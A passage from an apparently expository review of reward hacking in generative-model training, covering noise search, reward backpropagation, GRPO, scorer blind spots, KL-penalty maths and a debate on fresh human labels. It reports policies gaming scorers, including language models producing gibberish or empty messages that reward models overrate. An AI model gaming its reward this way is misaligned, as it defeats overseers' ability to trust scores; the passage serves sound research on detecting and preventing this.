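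The test of the penalty used scores that conflicted with the prompts, rewarding brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. Each search was run from 1,000 random seeds. The penalty slowed the rise in the score slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIP and a second image-text model. In example pairs with almost the same score, the image made with the penalty was also more likely to show the animal in the right colour, so the benefit does not seem to come just from searching less.

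The problem was much weaker with three scorers trained on human judgments: Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive people find a picture, and HPSv2 and PickScore, which predict which pictures people prefer for a prompt. Even without a penalty, the noise became improbable far more slowly. Tang and colleagues attribute this to Aesthetic Score itself giving strange images low scores, which would make the scorer part of the prior. With a tenth of the earlier penalty, raising Aesthetic Score no longer lowered the other two scores. In about five minutes per image, the search raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.4 to 8.6. Generating ordinary images for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.5.

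The other two scorers are an imperfect check, because they also learned from human preferences and may share some of Aesthetic Score's errors.

### Optimizing the noise at every step

Some samplers use random noise only at the start, while others add fresh noise at every step. Earlier work had mostly optimized the starting noise alone. Tang and colleagues optimized all the noise in a 50-step sampler, which gave the search more than 800,000 variables instead of 16,384.

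Searching over both the starting noise and the later noise can always score at least as high as searching over the starting noise alone. For any starting noise, some choice of the later noise makes the second kind of sampler reproduce the first kind's image exactly. This guarantee doesn't cover how quickly gradient ascent will find the best image, but in practice the larger search was also faster.

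A search with more freedom to raise the score can also move further from typical images. Noise added late in sampling has few denoising steps left, so the denoiser has less opportunity to turn it into part of a coherent scene. Samplers add less noise at that stage, which limits the effect. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that with a fixed number of search steps, direct noise optimization reached steadily higher Aesthetic Scores as the number of sampling steps grew. They interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking, though a freer search could also find better pictures.

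### Penalizing changes in the image instead

Zhai and colleagues argue that a penalty on the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They prove that no general guarantee exists by using a simple process with one number in place of an image. Each of T steps multiplies the number by θ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the results, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is

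θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1)) × (z₁ − z₂)².

With many steps and σ = 1, the factor in front of (z₁ − z₂)² is about 1.5 for θ = 2 and 49.5 for θ = 10, and it grows without limit as θ increases. For any fixed θ, however, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other.

The argument also does not quite apply to Tang and colleagues' penalty, which never required the noise to stay near its starting point. Two independent random latents are typically 181 units apart, yet both would receive only a small penalty. A more direct objection is that the penalty tests only a few statistical properties, so a latent can pass and still be atypical in other ways.

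MIRA, the method Zhai and colleagues propose, tries to keep the distribution of images close to what the starting noise would give. The exact divergence is too hard to compute, so the search minimizes

−r + β(S₀ − S).

S is a sum over the sampling steps. Each term is the squared length of the model's estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, multiplied by the variance of the noise at that step. S₀ is the same sum for the starting noise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation relies on several approximations. The algorithm computes S₀ once and keeps it fixed, so the penalty favours a larger S and can become negative, unlike a true KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues leave open how accurate the approximation is, so the case for MIRA depends on its results.

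They compared it with direct noise optimization, including Tang and colleagues' penalty, on Stable Diffusion and 45 animal prompts. The last row shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred MIRA's image:

| | Aesthetic Score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.367 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best of 50 ordinary images | 6.111 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| Direct noise optimization | 9.044 | 0.945 | 1.044 |
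| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.805 | 0.894 |
| Preference for MIRA over direct noise optimization | 80% | 78% | 64% |

In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to those from direct noise optimization in 80.3% of comparisons when both methods had maximized Aesthetic Score. MIRA's images were also much closer to the generator's ordinary output, with a CMMD distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for direct noise optimization. When prompted for a fly, direct noise optimization produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it, even with its penalty.

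But MIRA hardly raised Aesthetic Score. Picking the best of 50 ordinary images raised it more than twice as much in a third of the time. People may have preferred MIRA's pictures mainly because the search had changed them so little, and stopping direct noise optimization early might have done as well. Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping also keeps images closer to their prompts but gives a lower score. Comparing the two methods at equal scores would show whether MIRA does better than early stopping.

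The brightness and darkness results are better evidence that MIRA's penalty helps. In those tests, MIRA achieved more than 80% of the other method's gain and GPT-4o still preferred its images, although GPT-4o had been told to penalize pictures that were entirely white or black. The advantage was smaller on SDXL, a larger generator, where people chose MIRA's image 55.75% of the time when both methods maximized HPSv2.

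### Longer searches on one-step generators

Newer generators can turn noise into a finished image in a single step. Each iteration of a search therefore takes much less compute, so researchers can run longer searches. The starting noise is also the only thing left to optimize.

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) tracked four versions of the search for 500 steps on FLUX, an image generator whose latent has 65,536 numbers. The search maximized Aesthetic Score, and they used ImageReward, another scorer trained on human judgments, to check quality. Before the search, the images averaged 5.99 on Aesthetic Score and 0.83 on ImageReward.

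| Penalty on the latent | Aesthetic Score, 500 steps | ImageReward, 100 steps | ImageReward, 300 steps | ImageReward, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Length only | 8.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Tang and colleagues' penalty | 8.08 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Hwang and colleagues' penalty | 8.44 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Without a penalty, most of the damage came in the first 100 steps, when Aesthetic Score had risen only to 6.39. Quality can therefore fall before a search reaches extreme scores. Tang and colleagues' penalty prevented this early damage but became less effective as the search continued.

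Hwang and colleagues' penalty treats the latent as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In random noise, no band of frequencies is consistently stronger than another, so the penalty compares the average strength of small groups of waves with the value expected for noise. This detects patterns that a test of the latent's length misses. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s has exactly the right length for noise, and when they started from a checkerboard latent, penalties that did not depend on the arrangement of the numbers had not removed the pattern after 10,000 steps. They caution that even their penalty can be low for a latent that is not typical noise.

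The choice of scorer again made a large difference. When the search maximized PickScore instead, ImageReward rose slightly over 500 steps even without a penalty.

The ranking of the penalties also depends on their strength. Hwang and Sung later found that raising the weight on Tang and colleagues' penalty from 0.5 to 4 improved the scores used as checks without lowering Aesthetic Score. The decline in the table may therefore be partly due to a weight that was too low.

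Hwang and Sung object to penalties of this kind because a large enough gain in score can outweigh them. At every step, they instead replace both the gradient and the latent with the nearest vector that meets fixed conditions on the strength of each group of 16 waves. After 200 steps on FLUX, Aesthetic Score reached 8.91, against about 7.1 with the penalties, and PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all slightly above their starting values. Much looser conditions, which constrained only the waves as a whole, gave an Aesthetic Score of 7.88 and worse results on the other scorers. So restricting the search to noise-like changes seems to have made it both faster and safer, at least over 200 steps.

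The images still moved away from the generator's ordinary output. Their FID from a set of ordinary images was about 26, compared with 14.5 between two sets of ordinary images. Making the pictures more attractive requires some shift, but without human ratings it is hard to know how much of the shift was an improvement.

Fixed conditions also guarantee only the properties they specify. Hwang and Sung's conditions set the strength of the waves but not their positions. If all the waves in a FLUX latent peaked at the same place, they would add up to a single value of about 227, whereas random noise almost never contains a value above 6. Such a latent could still satisfy every condition, though a gradient search may never find one. *NoiseTilt* (2026) raises a different objection, that strict conditions also distort noise that was already suitable.

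Any test of a single latent has this difficulty, because probability theory describes how latents are distributed and cannot certify one of them as random. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, avoid it by training a separate network to correct every latent the generator receives. The generator's weights stay fixed. The network proposes a correction μ, the method adds random noise with standard deviation σ, and it rescales the result to the original length. They prove that the KL divergence between the corrected latents and ordinary ones is at most

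average of |μ|² / 2σ²,

where μ is the correction after any scaling. This does carry over to the images, unlike closeness between two individual latents, because passing two distributions through the same generator cannot make them easier to tell apart.

The guarantee is strong only for small corrections. If the length of μ equals σ, the divergence is at most 0.5. If μ is as long as the random noise added with it, about 128σ for 16,384 numbers, the limit rises to 8,192, which rules out almost nothing. Kim and colleagues report that their corrections raised the target scores while largely preserving quality and diversity.

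## Training the generator's weights against a fixed scorer

Policy training changes the generator's weights, whereas latent search leaves them unchanged. If the scorer stays fixed during this training, the setup resembles a GAN with a frozen discriminator. One critic expected such a GAN to make strange, nonhuman images.

### How a step on the weights moves an image

Suppose a generator has p weights and turns one latent into an image of d pixel values. Let J now be the Jacobian of that image in the weights, a table with d rows and p columns. If g is again the pixel gradient, a gradient step of size η on the weights changes the image by approximately

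Δx ≈ η J Jᵀ g.

The same formula applied to latent search, but there J had far fewer columns than rows, so the image could not move in most pixel-space directions. A large generator has more weights than its images have pixel values, so training the weights may allow movement in every direction. J Jᵀ still makes movement much slower in some directions than in others.

The two-pixel generator from earlier shows both effects. It always made two pixels of equal brightness. Now give it two adjustable weights, a and b, starting at a = 1 and b = 0:

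first pixel = (a + 0.1b)z, second pixel = (a − 0.1b)z.

The checkerboard gradient (4, −4) had no effect on latent search, but it does change the generator's weights. At z = 1, changing a doesn't raise the score, because the effects through the two pixels cancel. Raising b by one unit would raise the score by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so a step with η = 0.1 raises b by 0.08 and moves the pixels to 1.008 and 0.992. A brightness gradient of the same size, (4, 4), would have changed each pixel by 0.8, a hundred times as much.

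But the slow change adds up. If the gradient stays the same, b reaches 8 after 100 steps and the pixels are 1.8 and 0.2. Every latent now gives a first pixel nine times as bright as the second, although the scorer only rated the image from z = 1. Of the equal pairs that made up the generator's original range, only solid black remains.

In practice, training averages the gradient over many latents and prompts, so image i moves by approximately η Jᵢ × the average of Jⱼᵀgⱼ over all images j in the batch. Parts of the gradient that vary at random between images should mostly cancel, while changes that raise the score in many images add up. Policy training should therefore favour errors that the generator can exploit in the same way in every image, such as a colour cast or a texture, over static tailored to a single picture.

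### Passing the scorer's gradient into the weights

The most direct method computes this gradient exactly. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) described their version, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion in 50 denoising steps, scored them, and passed the gradient of the score back through the decoder and the denoising steps into the denoiser's weights. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

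To save memory, both groups froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. AlignProp added about 800,000 weights to a denoiser with 800 million. That is still about 49 for each of the 16,384 numbers in a compressed Stable Diffusion image, so training only the added weights could in principle push that image in any direction. The decoder stayed fixed, but the search by Shaar and colleagues showed that such a decoder can produce images that fool classifiers.

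In DRaFT, Clark and colleagues found that the generator's images improved at first, then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the scorer's units did not prevent this. When Prabhudesai and colleagues passed the gradient through every denoising step, their generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. They avoided this by stopping the gradient after a random number of steps.

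A loss of variety doesn't by itself prove that the scorer is wrong. If training rewards only a high average score, the best possible generator makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, even when the scorer is perfect. If the scorer ignores the prompt, as Aesthetic Score does, the best generator makes the same image for every prompt.

Checking one scorer against another gives better evidence of exploitation. Training on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287. Both scorers predict which pictures people prefer, yet training on PickScore produced only about a fifth of the gain. Some of the gap may instead reflect differences in taste between the people who supplied the two sets of judgments.

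Clark and colleagues also trained the generator against an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the setup closest to the early pixel searches. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the score rewarded images the classifier labelled "cat". The trained generator drew animals with catlike fur and markings but almost unchanged shapes. Pixel search on such a classifier usually produces static, so the generator seems to have kept much of its protective effect even as its weights changed. The catlike fur fits the expectation that training favours errors that work across many images. It also exploits a known weakness of ordinary classifiers, which rely heavily on texture. But the evidence is a small set of pictures, and longer training might have ended differently.

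In another experiment, the score rewarded images that are hard to compress. It measured compressibility accurately, but being hard to compress isn't desirable in itself. Overtraining filled the images with fine texture and destroyed their content. The generator can therefore learn to produce near-noise images when the score consistently rewards them.

### Learning only from samples

Policy-gradient methods never use the scorer's gradient. They rest on the identity

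gradient of the average score = average of r(x) × ∇log p(x),

where r(x) is the score of output x, p(x) is the probability that the model produces it, and both gradients are with respect to the weights. Training samples some outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and each output's weight in the update is

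A = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Outputs scoring 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 therefore have the same influence on training as outputs scoring 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a group's outputs are equally good, the scorer's small errors determine which of them training reinforces.

With unlimited samples from the same process, a policy-gradient method and a method like DRaFT would estimate the same gradient. With a realistic number, a policy-gradient method can reinforce only what appears in its samples, so at least a trace of an error must appear there before the method can reinforce it. A method like DRaFT uses the scorer's gradient, which can point towards an error that no sample contains.

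This limits each step more than the whole run, because the next samples come from the updated model. Suppose graininess is normally distributed across the original generator's images, and the scorer gives slightly higher scores to grainier images at every stage, so that each round of training raises the average by half the original standard deviation. After 20 rounds, the average image is 10 standard deviations grainier than at the start. The original generator would produce an image that grainy less than once in 10²² attempts.

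The direct comparisons don't test whether methods that use the scorer's gradient exploit its errors more easily, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues, whose experiments come next, attribute to an earlier paper. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT raised Aesthetic Score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models. With AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 result that took DDPO about 23 hours. People also judged AlignProp's images to be better in quality than DDPO's in 82.4% of comparisons. But DDPO had hardly raised the score by the end of training, so people were comparing images from a well-trained generator with images from one that had barely changed.

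A fair test would compare the two kinds of method at equal scores. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, made this kind of comparison for policy training of diffusion models, matching methods on Aesthetic Score and checking them on 12 other measures. They report that their own method kept more fidelity and diversity than the alternatives. They attribute reward hacking to a different feature of these methods: every denoising step is credited with the finished image's score. Early steps handle mostly noise and have little to do with that score, while late steps can only adjust details. Their method therefore applies the scorer only to the middle steps.

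Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in DRaFT-like methods as an adversarial attack on the scorer. They measured sharpness, the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score within a small distance ρ. As they trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All three can drift as training proceeds, so the correlations alone don't establish a cause.

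Their remedy is more informative. They replaced the score with its approximate minimum nearby,

r(x − ρ g/|g|), where g is the gradient of r at x,

and made a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. Each change reduced reward hacking on its own, and the combination worked better. Like randomized smoothing, this makes the scorer less sensitive without retraining it, and its success suggests that part of the problem lies in changes to the image too small to alter its quality.

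### Distorted objects that scorers overlook

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, give the most detailed account of what goes wrong under policy training. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They compared four choices of scorer:

- HPSv2 alone.
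- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things the prompt mentions.
- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps. With HPSv2 alone, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plotted that run only up to that point. Before the collapse, HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score rose while the images matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved the match to the prompt but lowered the measures of attractiveness. Combining the two kinds of scorer gave steadier but more moderate gains.

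The pictures showed the same biases. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated colours, and the other two led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar results for diffusion models. Preference scorers led to recurring styles and colours, and a scorer that checks for objects led to missing backgrounds. Adding a preference scorer brought the backgrounds back. A KL penalty also prevents the worst cases, though *GARDO* (2025) notes that it often slows learning.

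All four choices also left a fault in common. The images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out whether scorers notice such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. A tie counted as half right:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
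|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was near chance for different reasons. ORM and Grounding DINO gave most pairs the same score, but were right about three quarters of the time when the scores differed. Training on either would do little to steer the generator away from distortions. HPSv2 always gave the two images different scores, but these were almost unrelated to the distortions. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the distorted image higher more often than chance would explain, so training on them could make the problem worse.

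The experiment doesn't show that training caused the distortions. Hong and colleagues built a ninth scorer, ArtifactReward, by asking a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts and refining the wording of the question on labelled examples. It was right on 80% of the pairs. During training against the original scorers, ArtifactReward's ratings did not rise meaningfully, which suggests at least that training did not remove the distortions.

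Meanwhile, benchmark scores mostly went up. WISE uses GPT-4o to judge images, with 70% of the weight on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on attractiveness:

| Scorer used in training | Overall, 1 billion weights | Realism, 1 billion | Overall, 7 billion weights | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2783 | 0.3550 | 0.4685 | 0.5470 |
| HPSv2 | 0.3587 | 0.4515 | 0.4514 | 0.4745 |
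| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.4100 | 0.4689 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.4750 | 0.4852 | 0.5800 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.4805 | 0.5161 | 0.5697 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.3799 | 0.5760 | 0.4881 | 0.6605 |

The smaller model also improved on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, with every scorer. Its total rose from 0.9114 to between 0.9307 and 0.9850.

These gains have two possible explanations. The smaller model started out poor, so training may have improved it in many respects without improving its anatomy or geometry. The scorer would then be incomplete, which is a milder problem than being exploited. Alternatively, the benchmarks, whose judges are also AI models, may fail to detect the same distortions. The larger model's results support a mixed view. Training it on HPSv2 lowered its overall score and its realism, so at least in that case the rise in HPSv2 came with a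 real loss of quality.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised realism substantially in both models. But ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer, with a 20% error rate on the pairs, so longer training could exploit it too.

### A frozen scorer for video

Failures come much faster when the scorer takes the generator's internal data as input. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator, Wan2.1, with a scorer that rates the noisy, compressed video before the decoder runs. They first trained the scorer on pairs of real videos, with one in each pair labelled as better, and then froze it. The generated videos' scores approached the maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

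This is much closer to static than anything Hong and colleagues saw. Su and colleagues suggest three reasons for the speed: small changes to continuous numbers can change the score, there is no decoder between the generator and the scorer, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step.

The scorer takes its input from one of the generator's layers, so updating the generator also changes the input that the "frozen" scorer receives for the same video. The speed of this collapse may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly collapse would occur with a fully separate scorer.

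In a second run, the generator also kept learning to reproduce real videos, which helped keep its output close to them. The decline was slower, but the score still stopped reflecting quality. By step 500, the scorer gave generated videos an average of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. The generated videos had moved into a region of the scorer's feature space that contained almost no real videos, where the scorer gave uniformly high scores.

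Su and colleagues then updated the scorer as the generator changed. In the first version, training kept pushing the generator towards a fixed target score. CORE, their final method, differs in several ways:

1. The scorer learns to rank good real videos above both poor real videos and the generator's latest output. The poor real videos keep it from merely learning to tell real from generated.
2. The scorer gets five to ten updates for every update of the generator.
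3. The generator gets no push from the score once its video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt.
4. An extra term keeps its videos close to real ones in the scorer's features.

| Training | Step | Share of videos with clear motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.06% | 67.91 |
| Frozen scorer, with anchor | 500 | 54.17% | 67.07 |
| Frozen scorer, with anchor | 1,000 | 27.78% | 64.23 |
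| Updated scorer, fixed target, faster learning | 350 | 83.72% | 62.71 |
| Updated scorer, fixed target, faster learning | 450 | 16.67% | 57.61 |
| Updated scorer, fixed target, slower learning | 300 | 89.67% | 63.75 |
| Updated scorer, fixed target, slower learning | 750 | 19.44% | 62.10 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.72% | 64.40 |

Even with an updated scorer, motion under a fixed target first increased and then almost disappeared. The resulting near-still videos scored well on measures of consistency between frames, so an average over several measures hid part of the decline. Su and colleagues trace the loss of motion to the target of 0.9. The updated scorer gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training pushed it at every step. In CORE, the push from the score stopped at 44% of the steps.

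The evidence that CORE is stable is limited. The slower of the two fixed-target runs also looked good at step 400 but had collapsed by step 750, so a CORE run of 600 steps could still collapse later. Image quality also fell below that of the starting model. The figures vary between runs as well. In another result from Su and colleagues, training against the frozen scorer gave an image quality of 60 and almost no loss of motion at step 500.

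### Fluent and unreadable text

Developers also train language models this way, using a reward model to score written answers. High-scoring gibberish would correspond to static, and fluent text that the reward model overrates would correspond to a distorted but realistic picture.

Gibberish can score highly on a reward model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on a leading benchmark for reward models. They scrambled a language model's output before it reached the reward model, so fluent answers arrived as nonsense. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments numbered in a fixed vocabulary. In one version of the scrambling, they looked up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. In the other, they used the same random shuffle of the vocabulary throughout.

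They then trained the language model with GRPO and no KL penalty, using only the reward model's scores:

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained, with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained, with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

The highest-scoring texts consisted of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages. Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't overrate all unfamiliar text. As with images, optimization easily finds errors that would rarely turn up by chance.

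The scorer and training algorithm in this experiment were ordinary, but the scrambling was unusual because it put the first samples outside natural language. Normal policy training starts from fluent answers. Half-garbled versions of those answers would probably score worse, so a method that reinforces only sampled outputs has no easy way to reach the gibberish. If so, fluent text protects the scorer much as a generator does in latent search, by limiting where the search takes place. The scorer remains just as easy to fool outside that region.

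Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also used reinforcement learning against several large reward models to find poor answers with high scores. They did not scramble the text, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the answers stayed readable. Reward models also tend to overrate long answers, flattery and a persuasive tone. When a language model acts as judge, a stray phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, can raise the score. In ordinary training, fluent text that misleads the scorer therefore seems more likely than scrambled text. It is also harder for people to catch, because a long and confident answer may impress them too.

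Bukharin and colleagues added the answers they had found to the reward model's training data. Policy training against the improved reward model was more stable and gave better results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. With adversarially trained reward models, the policies stayed closer to the starting model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. The judge may share some of the reward model's errors, but it would be unlikely to prefer answers from policies that had merely learned less, so the result suggests that the reward models had become harder to exploit.

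### Whether fresh labels are enough

In much of this work the scorer stays fixed, but developers can collect new human judgments during training. Two AI safety researchers have debated how far this solves the problem. The more optimistic one describes a cycle in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model, people judge some of the resulting outputs, and their judgments correct the reward model. On this view, the reward model only has to be accurate about the current policy's outputs, and each batch of labels permits a little more optimization.

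On this view, a reward model that is easy to fool requires extra labels but does no other harm. The problem is then sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each label, and larger models have been getting better at that. These failures should also appear early and make products visibly worse, so companies have a strong reason to fix them.

The other researcher accepts the argument for ordinary cases but thinks the number of labels could be enormous. Suppose a reward model has 20 separate weaknesses that an answer can exploit in any combination. Twenty labels are enough if each one fixes a weakness wherever it appears, but if the model needs a label for every combination, it needs 2²⁰, or about a million. Developers might as well then train the policy directly on human judgments. Deliberate adversarial training has improved robustness without eliminating attacks, and this researcher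 sees no reason why the accidental version in the cycle should do better.

The number of labels needed could also rise with the difficulty of the task. Much of today's training draws out abilities that a model already has, which takes few labels. Teaching a model to outperform people would take many more steps, and labels might not arrive fast enough. People may also be unable to judge the outputs, in which case they can't provide corrections. The optimist agrees that the cycle requires people who are not easily fooled, but treats that as a separate problem.

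The optimist and the sceptic also disagree about how much harm is done before the reward model is corrected. The optimist expects a policy that has exploited the reward model for a while to be less useful but no more dangerous. The sceptic worries that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a tendency that later training teaches the model to hide. One precaution would be to train a policy, use judgments of its outputs to correct the reward model, then discard the policy and restart from the last checkpoint. This would be slow, but the final policy would have been rewarded less for exploiting errors.

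In the video experiments with the frozen scorer and no anchor, blur appeared after 15 updates, which leaves little time for people to respond. Su and colleagues avoided the delay of collecting new judgments of generated videos by using real videos with existing labels as the standard. That works as long as good real examples are better than the generator's output. It doesn't help with the sceptic's hardest case, where the aim is to produce something better than any example in the data.

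## How much a penalty for leaving the starting model protects

Developers often add a KL penalty to policy training to keep the model's outputs where the scorer is accurate. Unlike the fixed generator in latent search, the penalty only lowers the reward for unusual outputs, so a high enough score can outweigh it.

### The distribution that the penalty favours

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the starting model produces output x, and p(x) the probability after training. The KL divergence between them is

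KL = sum over all x of p(x) × log(p(x)/p₀(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely did. Training then maximizes

average of r(x) − β × KL,

where r is the score and β the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a constant λ, and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

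r(x) − β × (log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is therefore the starting distribution, reweighted by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior that the score updates. Classifier guidance combines a prior and a scorer in the same way, with the guidance scale in the place of 1/β.

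### A one-in-a-billion error

Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of bad output once in a billion attempts. The scorer gives these outputs a score that is Δ higher than everything else, and scores everything else equally. Under the best policy, the odds of a bad output are

10⁻⁹ × exp(Δ/β).

| Δ/β | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 300 |
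| 20.7 | about half |
| 25 | 98.6% |

The protection fails abruptly. If Δ is 1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 takes the policy from one bad output in 45,000 to almost all bad outputs. Making bad outputs rarer in the starting model helps only a little. If they started at one in a trillion, they would make up half of the policy's outputs at Δ/β = 27.6 instead of 20.7.

Putting half the probability on the bad outputs costs

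½ × ln(0.5/10⁻⁹) + ½ × ln(0.5) ≈ 9.7 nats.

For comparison, best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Its divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. A bad output can be selected only if it is among the 1,000 samples, which happens about once in a million tries.

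A trained policy with the same divergence of 5.9 nats could produce bad outputs 31% of the time. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy produces, so a few outputs can become hugely more likely if the probabilities of the rest change little. Best-of-n can never make an output more than n times as likely as before, but it requires n attempts for every answer.

### Starting models that rule nothing out

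The reweighting formula gives an output zero probability only if the starting model does. Language models normally give every next token some probability, so they also give every text some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a starting model, the best policy under a KL penalty also gives every output some probability. The paper presents this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs, but it also means the penalty cannot exclude a bad output.

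Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good predictive model will often assign too much probability to bad behaviour. Even if the people whose writing it learned from would never do a certain thing, the model will still give it some probability in an unfamiliar situation, because the training data don't show what those people would do there. Policy training can then amplify that small probability.

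Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. They prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets close to the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the predictor stays small. The upper limit on that divergence depends on how short a program can describe the event and the reward, and not directly on the amount of training data. No real model is such a predictor, so they also ran an experiment.

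A policy built on the language model Mixtral wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Instead of a penalty for diverging from the original Mixtral, the policy had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence over the whole conversation. It learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies, and the classifier gave these a neutral 0.5. The policy could keep this up reliably with 20 nats and had moderate success with 10.

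Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Once a conversation contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further silences added very little divergence. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence were at least as full of silence, even though the divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching as better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

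Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious starting model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and assign the remaining probability to asking for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, anything those people would never do starts with a probability of zero and stays there throughout training. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

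### When errors have heavy tails

In the one-in-a-billion example, the scorer overrated every bad output by the same amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied scorers whose rare errors can be arbitrarily large. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

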